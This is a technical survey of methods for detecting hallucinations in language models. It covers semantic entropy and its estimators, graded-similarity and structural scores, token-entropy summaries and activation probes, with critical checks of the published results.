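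Adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers counts the frequency of "Saudi Arabia" twice, once through its probability and once through the number of times the model produced it. The definition of semantic entropy uses the summed probabilities of distinct wordings. Including each wording once gives Saudi Arabia a share of 0.61 and brings the entropy to 1.24 nats, much closer to the result from counting. A published semantic entropy is hard to interpret without knowing the base of the logarithm and how repeated answers were treated. Part of the entropy in this example does not reflect error, since Kuwait and Qatar are American allies too.

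The 2023 estimator averaged the log-probabilities with equal weight for each sample, while the 2024 version weights them by probability. In a blog post about the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues report that this change gave much better results. They also fixed software bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

### The *Nature* experiments

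Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP), with 400 test questions from each. The models answered each question in one sentence. Some datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes with them.

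GPT-3.5 tested the answers for entailment. The researchers calculated the entropy from ten varied answers, but used a separate eleventh answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, to decide whether a model was right. They asked GPT-4 whether this answer meant the same as the dataset's reference answer.

They compared semantic entropy with three other scores:

| Score | How it works | Average AUROC |
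|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Groups ten answers by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own answers and asks whether the best one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Uses the probabilities of the wordings, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Trains a classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The averages cover all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Naive entropy starts from the same samples, so the gap of 0.10 is a fair estimate of what grouping adds. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Embedding regression learns from labelled examples, and its performance fell when those examples came from a different dataset. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might shrink in stronger models.

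Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats every time. The wrong answers in these tests included such errors, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That figure comes from tests on models from 2023. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports 0.66 to 0.78 for Mistral Instruct and two newer models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

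### Splitting a long text into claims and questions

Comparing whole paragraphs reveals little, because each makes many claims and two paragraphs may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not work either. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on biographies, one version of a sentence might describe the person's family and the next their profession, so the variation came from the choice of topic rather than uncertainty about the facts.

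Their solution is to turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into single factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, in two batches of three.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
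5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

With four answers per question, the score cannot exceed 1.39 nats. Checking each claim requires 18 new answers, plus the entailment tests and the prompts used to generate the questions. Refusals need a special rule because three replies of "unknown" have the same meaning and would suggest certainty. If more than half the replies contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software assigns the maximum entropy.

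The researchers tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. Because they had only GPT-4's text, they used the version that counts answers. This version had a higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. The sample is small, and all the claims came from one model. Most of the method's mistakes came from the questions it wrote, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

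### How many answers, and at what temperature

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call about five answers "plenty", although the *Nature* experiments used ten. They estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once. A later method, semantic entropy probes, estimates the score from a single run. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a related score with 2 to 14 answers, in which the AUROC generally rose up to ten answers and then levelled off.

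A small sample can miss disagreement. If a model departs from its usual answer 20% of the time, five samples will fail to show this about a third of the time, and ten samples about a tenth. A small sample also gives coarse scores. Five answers can form only 7 patterns of group sizes, so the counted entropy has 7 possible values, while ten answers can form 42 patterns. With only five samples, many questions will have the same score, which limits the choice of threshold. Taking more samples doesn't reveal an error that a model always repeats. When Li and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, all ten were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations.

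Farquhar and colleagues did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. But entropy rises with temperature, so a threshold chosen at one temperature will flag too few or too many answers at another, even if the ranking of questions barely changes.

### Deciding which answers share a meaning

Farquhar and colleagues considered two kinds of entailment model. One is a general chatbot with a suitable prompt, such as GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The other is DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model that is trained specifically to recognise entailment and needs less compute. DeBERTa worked better for the biographies, where the answers were only a few words long. The researchers also loosened the rule there, so that two answers matched if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

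The software sometimes separates answers that agree and sometimes merges answers that differ. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The strict rule put these in separate groups, and the resulting high entropy was a false sign of confabulation. When the question was which organ encephalitis inflames, the software merged "brain" with "central nervous system", which hid a real difference. Whether two answers agree depends on how much detail the question calls for, so Farquhar and colleagues advise checking the groups by hand on examples from the intended use.

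Abdaljalil and colleagues replace entailment with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They group answers whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In their example, six answers are given to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three are Earth, two are Saturn and one is Mars. An entailment model sorted them into five groups instead of three, partly because "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn" but not the other way around. This error raises the entropy from 1.01 to 1.56 nats.

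SINdex also multiplies each group's share by the average similarity of the answers within it before applying the entropy formula. With Llama-2-7b-chat, SINdex had an AUROC of 0.821 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.763 for semantic entropy. The respective scores were 0.833 and 0.739 on NQ, 0.827 and 0.764 on SQuAD, and 0.940 and 0.870 on BioASQ.

The comparison may favour SINdex, because the researchers also used embeddings to decide which answers were right. An answer counted as a hallucination unless its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95, a strict test that could reject a correct answer worded differently. A judge that does not rely on embeddings would make the result more convincing.

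The formula does not cover groups of one answer, which have no pairs from which to calculate an average similarity, so anyone implementing the index must choose a value for them. Less similar answers within a group can also lower the index. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that they always raise it, but this argument fails because the adjusted shares no longer add up to 1. For five groups, each with two identical answers, the index is 1.61, and it falls to 1.58 if the similarity within every group drops to 0.95.

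### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Even with perfect grouping, entropy calculated from counts is too low on average. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats, and a user samples it twice. The samples agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and otherwise differ, giving 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. The shortfall shrinks with more samples, but it is larger when the model has many rare answers, since most of them will not appear in the sample.

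*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on five models with up to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so the paper used the probability-weighted estimate from 100 samples instead. Estimates made by counting meanings among ten answers were clearly too low on average. The weighted estimate also tends to be too low, because it too ignores meanings that don't appear in the sample.

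The usual corrections for meanings that a sample has missed come from ecology, where they are used to estimate how many species a survey has missed. They start with the singletons, which are the meanings that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen meanings, is the number of singletons divided by the number of samples. For ten answers, the estimate is 1/10 if they fall into groups of 9 and 1, and zero if they fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, because no meaning then appears only once.

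The Chao–Shen estimator uses this figure to correct the entropy. It multiplies every observed share p by the coverage C, which is one minus the missing mass, and then computes

H = −Σ Cp log(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

for n samples. The divisor is the chance that a meaning with probability Cp turns up at least once. A meaning with an even chance of appearing gets double weight, to stand in for a similar one that happened not to appear. For groups of 9 and 1, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.53 nats. For 5, 3 and 2 it rises only from 1.03 to 1.08. If all ten answers differ, the coverage is zero and the formula breaks down.

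McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid that avoids this failure. It replaces C with the number of meanings observed divided by an estimate of how many exist. They take the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and one calculated from a graph, or only the graph estimate if every answer is different. The graph links every pair of answers with a strength equal to the average of their two entailment probabilities. A standard calculation from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix gives 3 if the answers form three separate clusters, and a value between whole numbers if the clusters overlap.

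The table gives the mean squared error for Llama-3.1-8B with ten samples, again treating the value from 100 samples as the true value. POTATO is a small set of questions with many correct answers, up to 722 for a single question.

| Dataset | Counting only | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

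The hybrid had the lowest error for every model and dataset, but a corrected entropy from ten samples is still a rough estimate, because a mean squared error of 0.80 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9.

### Does a better estimate find more errors?

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions, and the Chao–Shen correction can change that ranking because it depends on singletons, the meanings that appear in only one answer. Suppose ten answers to one question split 5 and 5 between two meanings, and ten answers to another split 8, 1 and 1 among three. The entropy calculated from the observed frequencies is higher for the first question, at 0.69 against 0.64. The correction leaves the first at 0.69 but raises the second to 1.00. The corrected entropy may well be more accurate, since two singletons suggest further unseen meanings. But the uncorrected ranking could be the better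 guide to error, because the model's most common answer appeared eight times out of ten for the second question and only five times for the first.

The correction helped in tests by McCabe and colleagues, who compared eleven scores by how often each beat the others at detecting wrong answers. The hybrid entropy ranked above the other versions of semantic entropy, including the one weighted by token probabilities. But estimating just the number of meanings did better still. The graph-based estimate, used alone, had a 95% interval for its rank of first to third, and the hybrid estimate had first to fourth. An estimated count of meanings may therefore be enough for someone who only needs to decide which questions to check.

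The count is less trustworthy as a number. Good–Turing estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen meanings, and McCabe and colleagues convert this into a number of meanings as if all meanings were equally likely. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example where the result is far too low. A model answers the question about the oil producer 15 times, giving six meanings, three of which appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 0.20. The true missing mass is 0.21, spread over 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 0.01 each. The estimate of the missing mass is close, but the conversion gives 7.5 meanings in total when there are 27.

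### Estimating the missing mass from few samples

Good–Turing depends on a few singletons, so it varies a lot in small samples. *SENECA* (2026), which presents another estimator for small samples, cites a result that Good–Turing's worst-case mean squared error is at least about 0.608/n. With ten samples, that is a typical error of about 0.25 in the worst case, for a quantity between 0 and 1.

In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan and colleagues try to make the estimate more stable by moving it towards 0.5, and they move it further when singletons hold more of the observed probability. In the oil example, this raises the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204 and reduces the error from 0.010 to 0.006. The estimate improved because the true missing mass was higher; had it been 0.19, the correction would have made the estimate worse. The correction is also very small by design, and with the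 settings used throughout the paper it can never move an estimate of 0.20 above 0.206.

The 360 experiments included 144 on artificial distributions and 216 on words from Shakespeare and a Google corpus. The adjusted estimator performed about as well as Good–Turing on the artificial distributions and better on the heavier-tailed Google corpus. None of the experiments tested whether the estimator detects hallucinations, so the only support for using it that way is the example about oil.

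*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) does test detection. Like McCabe and colleagues' hybrid, it combines a Good–Turing estimate with a graph of the answers, but it shifts between them gradually according to the estimated coverage. Its gains came mostly at the smallest sample sizes, where the bias is greatest.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings, updates their plausibility after each answer, and averages the entropy over them. If only two meanings are possible and every split of probability between them is equally plausible beforehand, the expected entropy is 0.42 nats after three identical answers and 0.25 after ten. Estimating entropy from the counts alone gives zero both times, although ten identical answers are much stronger evidence of consistency than three. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to semantic entropy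 and reports the same detection performance with 41% fewer generated answers on average. This correction has the most direct practical benefit of those described here, because generating answers takes up a large part of the computation.

### Adjusting unstable probabilities

The Miami researchers' earlier paper, on hallucinations, corrects the probabilities of the answers instead of the missing mass. It also replaces Shannon's entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −log Σ p². The sum Σ p² is the probability that two answers drawn at random share a meaning. For groups of 5, 3 and 2 answers, the sum is 0.38 and the entropy is 0.97 nats.

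The method uses mathematics from quantum physics, but no quantum computer, to estimate how sensitive each answer's probability is to small disturbances. It then adjusts the probabilities to increase entropy, changing the less stable ones more. Vipulanandan and colleagues compared it with other scores in 116 experiments on eight models and report that it did better in most pairwise comparisons, including when they compressed the models to 8-bit or 4-bit precision. All the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the method needs token probabilities, so it does not work from text alone.

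Their explanation of the oil example does not match their figures. They write that accounting for instability lowered the entropy and raised the probability of "Saudi Arabia". In their table, that probability falls from 0.888 to 0.859, and the Rényi entropy calculated from the same table rises from 0.23 to 0.30 nats after the adjustment. It looks lower in the paper because they compare it with the Shannon entropy of the same answers, which is 0.52 nats. The results may still hold, but a fair test of the adjustment has to compare Rényi entropy with and without it.

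### Graded similarity

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so it cannot represent the partial agreement between "1998" and "1 October 1998". Kernel language entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows degrees of similarity. It puts the similarities between all the answers into a matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, which physicists call the von Neumann entropy.

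For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers are unrelated (s = 0), as for two separate groups, and zero if they are identical (s = 1). If s is 0.8, which might suit the two dates, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats. A borderline pair then adds a little to the score, and a small error in judging similarity no longer moves an answer from one group to another.

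In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, kernel language entropy had a rank interval of first to third, tied with the graph-based count of meanings and ahead of every version of semantic entropy. Both leading scores use graded similarity, which suggests that dividing answers strictly into groups loses useful information. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, which combines the similarities of all pairs without forming groups, came sixth. These methods require choosing more settings, such as the similarity function and its scale, and their scores are harder to explain than a count of groups.

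### Structure among the answers

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, argue that kernel language entropy still treats similarity as symmetric, although entailment often runs in one direction only, and does not capture groups within groups. Two models might each spread their answers evenly over several meanings, with one model's answers all varieties of urban greening and the other's unrelated. Semantic entropy gives both the same score, although the first model's answers effectively agree.

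SeSE builds a directed graph of the answers, weights each link by the probability that one answer entails the other, and automatically removes weak links. It then looks for the hierarchy of groups that gives the shortest description of a random walk on the graph. The score is the length of that description, called the structural entropy. Zhao and colleagues tested SeSE on 29 model-dataset pairs and report that it significantly outperformed the alternatives, including kernel language entropy.

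Structural entropy measures how well organised the answers are, which is not quite the same as how far they agree. For example, four answers might form two pairs that contradict each other, with a link of strength 1 within each pair and none between them. The basic formula for undirected graphs, on which SeSE builds, gives 1 bit. If all four answers agree and every link has strength 1, the best hierarchy gives 1.67 bits. Semantic entropy ranks the two cases the other way round, giving 1 bit when the pairs contradict each other and zero when all four answers agree. SeSE modifies the formula for directed graphs, and its reported results suggest that it works on typical questions, but its score for a set of identical answers is worth checking before it is adopted.

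For long texts, Zhao and colleagues split several complete responses into claims and link each claim to the responses in a second graph. Claims that a random walk often reaches get low scores, and claims on the edge of the graph get high scores. The method does not need to reconstruct questions, which caused most of the mistakes in Farquhar and colleagues' work on biographies.

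## Scoring an answer from a single run of the model

Sampling several answers multiplies the computation needed for every question. A developer with access to token probabilities or internal activations can instead score an answer from the single run that produced it, by combining the answer's token entropies or applying a trained probe to the activations.

### Combining the entropies of an answer's tokens

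An answer of 20 tokens has 20 entropies, and a detector must reduce them to one number. The table compares the usual methods on three invented answers.

| Answer | Token entropies (nats) | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 2.0, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | The same four as A, then eight of 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.27 | 2.0 |

The sum grows with every token, so it partly measures the answer's length. The mean, which researchers call length-normalised entropy, corrects for this but gives A and B the same value, although A has one very uncertain token and B is mildly uncertain throughout. Routine words also lower the mean. If the third token of A begins an invented name, then C contains the same invention, but its mean is less than half as high. The maximum comes from that token in both answers, but it ignores all the others, and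 a long answer has more chances to contain one high value. Like entropy over exact wordings, all three measures also rise when a model is unsure only about how to phrase its answer.

A single low-probability token can still be informative. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested ways to predict whether Qwen3-4B could solve a mathematics problem. The lowest token probability in one answer had a macro-F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for simple agreement, both of which used five answers. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the two outcomes and averages the results. The lowest token probability corresponds to the highest surprisal, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a maximum.

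### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum by comparing both with the entropies found in sound answers. Their Calibrated Entropy Score takes four steps:

1. Collect answers from the model, and have a person or another model remove the hallucinated ones.
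2. Pool the entropies of all the tokens in the remaining answers. For any value z, let F(z) be the share of these entropies that are no higher than z.
3. For a new answer, find the mean entropy and the maximum entropy, and look up F for each.
4. Take the geometric mean of the two positions, √(F(mean) × F(maximum)).

Suppose a new answer has a mean entropy of 0.8 nats and a maximum of 2.1. If 90% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.8 or less and 98% have 2.1 or less, the score is √(0.90 × 0.98) = 0.94, where a higher score is a stronger warning.

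The score separates answers A and B. If 85% of the reference tokens are at or below 0.6 and 97% are at or below 2.0, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.85. Dilution is still a problem. If C's mean of 0.27 is at position 0.75, C also scores 0.85, which is below A's 0.91.

A score of 0.94 ranks the highest token entropy in an answer against single tokens in the reference, so it is neither a 94% probability of hallucination nor a percentile among sound answers. Even a sound answer's maximum tends to rank high because it is a maximum. If token entropies are independent, its average position is m/(m + 1) for an answer of m tokens, which is 0.83 for 5 tokens and 0.98 for 50. A fixed threshold will therefore treat short and long answers differently, although Villani and colleagues describe the score as comparable across models and tasks without resetting the threshold.

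### Results on eight question sets

Villani and colleagues tested the score on eight sets of questions covering trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and arithmetic. They used six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four closed ones from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o mini), usually with 500 answers for each pairing of model and question set. Language models judged whether the answers were right.

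Across the 80 pairings, the median AUROC was 0.653 for the more elaborate score and 0.652 for the plain mean entropy. The elaborate score came out ahead often enough for the difference to be statistically significant, but a gain this small would rarely change which answers a user checks. Its formula also ranked best among 44 ways of combining summary statistics compared on the same 80 pairings, so part of the small lead may come from choosing the formula that suited these data.

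The researchers built the reference distribution from the same 500 answers they used to compute the AUROC. This probably matters little, because the reference hardly affects the ranking. An answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another never scores lower, so the reference can reverse their order only when the mean and the maximum disagree. That also explains why the score worked equally well when the researchers left hallucinated answers in the reference, and why replacing half the reference tokens with hallucinated ones moved the median AUROC by only 0.0002. They present this as robustness, but it also means that the calibration adds little to the ranking.

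The evidence that the shape of the entropy distribution carries a signal beyond its mean is weaker than it looks. Tokens from sound and hallucinated answers had significantly different entropy distributions in 72 of the 80 pairings, and in all 80 after the researchers subtracted each group's mean. The subtraction may have created some of these differences. If most tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero, subtracting two different means moves these clusters apart. The differences before subtraction were also small. The largest gap between the two groups in the share of tokens below any given entropy was typically 10 percentage points.

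The study's figures for perplexity are also doubtful. Perplexity and mean entropy have identical AUROCs, to three decimals, in all 80 pairings. They should differ, because the paper defines perplexity using surprisals, not entropies. The most likely explanation is that the code took the exponential of the mean entropy, which leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

Methods that need ten answers did no better. Versions of kernel language entropy, which uses graded similarity between answers, had medians of 0.647 to 0.651, and the Calibrated Entropy Score beat semantic entropy in 72% of pairings. All the medians are low, and well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on different models and question sets. Villani and colleagues supplied a passage with the TriviaQA questions, while Farquhar and colleagues withheld such passages.

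With one extra run, the model can be asked whether its answer is true. This method gave the best result for GPT-4o mini on six of the eight question sets, with AUROCs of up to 0.85, but for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters it was close to chance on most sets. A developer using a strong closed model should therefore try it before anything more complicated.

### What the error guarantee promises

Villani and colleagues prove that the score's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer. Their bound on the chance of wrongly flagging a sound answer is

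exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²)

where m is the number of tokens, μ₀ is the mean token entropy in sound answers, μ is the mean entropy that corresponds to the threshold, and d is the size of the vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a threshold 0.5 nats above the sound average, the bound for a ten-token answer is 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. It falls to 5% at about 800 tokens. If a service returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so that d is 20, the bound is 57% for ten tokens and falls to 5% at 54. The answers in the experiments were much shorter than that, with medians of 4 to 15 tokens depending on the question set.

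The proof also makes strong assumptions. It treats the entropies within an answer as independent draws from one distribution, although each token depends on those before it. The researchers found little correlation between neighbouring tokens, with a median of 0.06, but their test can miss correlation in short answers. In an answer of ten tokens, it counts a correlation as significant only above 0.62. The proof also assumes that hallucinated answers have a higher mean entropy, and that they can contain a token with a higher entropy than any token in a sound answer. The last assumption is hard to accept, because sound answers also have places where many words would fit.

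To check the theory, the researchers built artificial answers by drawing token entropies at random from the pooled data. The error rate fell below 0.1% at 1,000 tokens. Random drawing makes the tokens independent, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't test its main assumption, which is that independence. Even these idealised answers had error rates of 30% to 40% at around ten tokens.

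A separate guarantee covers the reference distribution. Under its formula, 738 sound answers are enough to put every position within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence. Even then, the score could be off by as much as 0.32, but by no more than 0.11 if both true positions are at least 0.9.

### Borrowing probabilities from a second model

The four OpenAI models in these tests returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If a service returns only text, the entropies have to come from an open model, so they reflect that model's uncertainty. Pesaranghader and Li warn that this can bias the score if the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture.

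Suppose a large closed model gives the correct year of an obscure treaty a probability of 0.95 and one other year 0.05. Its entropy is 0.20 nats. A small open model with no information about the treaty spreads its probability evenly over 20 years, so its entropy is 3.00 nats. The borrowed score raises a false alarm because it reflects the small model's lack of information. The borrowed score can also miss a guess by the closed model, if the context leads the open model to give the guessed name a high probability.

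Using surprisal instead of entropy does not solve the problem, because the average surprisal estimates a cross-entropy, and a single text is not enough to separate the closed model's own entropy from the mismatch between the two models. Borrowed probabilities are best treated as a second model's assessment of the text, and a developer should test them against answers of known accuracy before relying on them.

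### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

Reading a model's activations avoids the need to summarise its token entropies. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict from one run whether the semantic entropy of ten answers would be high or low. They built the training data as follows:

1. Give the model a question, have it write its most probable answer, and save the activations at one layer and one token position.
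2. Sample ten more answers to the question at temperature 1, and calculate their semantic entropy by counting meanings.
3. Label each question "high" or "low", using the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 2.30, it would fall between 0.33 and 1.61.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.

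Logistic regression multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability, so it adds almost no computation to producing an answer. The sampling takes much more computation but happens only during training. Training doesn't require correct answers, so any suitable collection of questions will do.

The researchers tested probes at every layer and at two positions, the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the last token of the answer before the end marker. They used five models, including Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and four question sets. For short answers, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and generally did better at later layers. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle. Kossen and colleagues suggest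 that in these answers the final layers are used to choose the next word, which often has little to do with uncertainty about the answer.

Probes on the last token of the question did only slightly worse. A system could therefore decline a question, or send it to a stronger model, before generating any text.

On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, probes for the smaller Llama 2 did very well even at early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising the type of question.

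### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes with correctness probes, which use the same activations but are trained on whether each answer was right or wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same sets, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes.

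On question sets that the probes were not trained on, the entropy probes did better for every model. Their average lead was 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.077 for the smaller Llama 2, and 0.022 for the larger Llama 2, which was the smallest lead. They still did not match the methods that sample ten answers.

The researchers offer two explanations. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the activations may represent it more directly than they represent correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that don't work on other questions, such as recognising a subject in which the model usually fails.

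An entropy probe is also limited, because it learns to predict semantic entropy, which is low when the model repeats the same error every time. A correctness probe is at least trained on data that labels such errors as wrong.

### Probes for names, dates and citations in long answers

One score for a long answer does not show which parts are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries and an annotator can look them up.

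To get labels, the researchers prompted models for long, detailed texts on scientific topics, famous people, references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as hallucinated and trained a probe near the model's final layer to predict these labels. Training first rewarded correct scores on every token of an entity and later considered only the highest-scoring token, since in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

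They also trained a stronger version using LoRA, a technique that adds small adjustments to the model's own weights. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
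| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data contained no questions from HealthBench or MATH, so these correctness probes carried over to new tasks. This qualifies Kossen and colleagues' finding, because their correctness probes learned from a few sets of short questions, and broader training data may remove much of the disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues did not test semantic entropy probes, so there is no direct comparison. Breadth clearly matters in their experiments. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

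Token entropy did surprisingly well on short answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1, it reached 0.938 on TriviaQA, ahead of the linear probe at 0.918 and semantic entropy at 0.910. Villani and colleagues got only 0.727 from mean entropy on TriviaQA with the similar Llama 3. The two studies used different prompts, labels and tokens. Obeso and colleagues used only the highest entropy within the name or phrase that answered the question. Choosing the right tokens may matter more than choosing between a mean and a more elaborate formula.

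The probes are still far from reliable. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of non-hallucinated entities, the LoRA probe on the larger Llama detects 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, while the linear probe detects 65% and token entropy detects 30%. The probes may also miss a false statement about two real people, because it may contain no invented entity.

The labels contain many errors too. When the researchers planted 904 false details in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if one entity in five were false, 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be mistaken. A high AUROC therefore shows close agreement with Claude's labels but is somewhat weaker evidence of agreement with the facts.

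### What a probe reveals about a model's uncertainty

A successful linear probe shows that the activations contain, in a simple form, information related to the probe's label. That information could be the model's uncertainty, but it could also be the type of question, the subject or how obscure a name is, any of which may be related to both varied answers and wrong ones.

Kossen and colleagues tested their interpretation by giving the model a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The smaller Llama 2's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. A probe trained without passages also gave lower probabilities of high entropy, which suggests that its predictions depended on the model's state and not just the subject of the question. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control, since any added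 text changes the activations.

Other results suggest that detecting hallucination does not require access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe attached to one model to score another model's answers. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe scored answers from its own model. A Llama probe scoring Mistral's answers has no access to Mistral's uncertainty, so it must rely on Llama's knowledge of the subject or on features of the text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text contains true facts that a smaller model has not learned.

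Villani and colleagues also tested a method with even less access to the model. They trained a classifier on sentence embeddings from a small separate model, which use nothing from inside the model that answered. The classifier had the highest AUROC in 32 of the 80 pairings, more than any other method, although its AUROC fell below 0.5 on some arithmetic sets. The text of an answer evidently contains some signs that it is likely to be wrong.

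The LoRA results are even harder to interpret as measures of uncertainty, because LoRA changes how the model processes text, and the adjusted model may compute something that the original did not. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so whatever it finds was already there. Yang and colleagues likewise got their best predictions by changing the solver, using reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models to decide, before answering, whether they could solve a problem. These models scored 0.84 to 0.85 on mathematics, against 0.62 to 0.73 for separate probes and adapters. The trained models also wrote a short rationale before deciding, so they could use more computation than a probe that reads one set of activations.

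Even if a probe tracks uncertainty, the model may not use that information. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and observing what the model does. Obeso and colleagues cite interpretability research that did this and found directions in the activations that indicate whether a model recognises an entity and influence whether it answers or declines. This is stronger evidence than any AUROC that a model uses an internal signal, but it concerns recognition of entities, which is narrower than uncertainty about an answer.

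## Testing whether a score finds hallucinations

In recent tests on question answering, semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.85. Much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the questions, labelled the answers and set up the comparison. In a sound test, researchers choose suitable questions and models, label the answers, compute the score without using those labels, compare it with simple alternatives and repeat the test on new tasks.

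### Choosing the questions and models

The model under test should write its own answers, because when a test set supplies ready-made right and wrong answers, a detector may simply learn how the wrong ones differ in style. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets, four of which put ready-made answers in the prompt. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, measures how activations change between layers. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a set of general-knowledge questions with wrong answers written by ChatGPT. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

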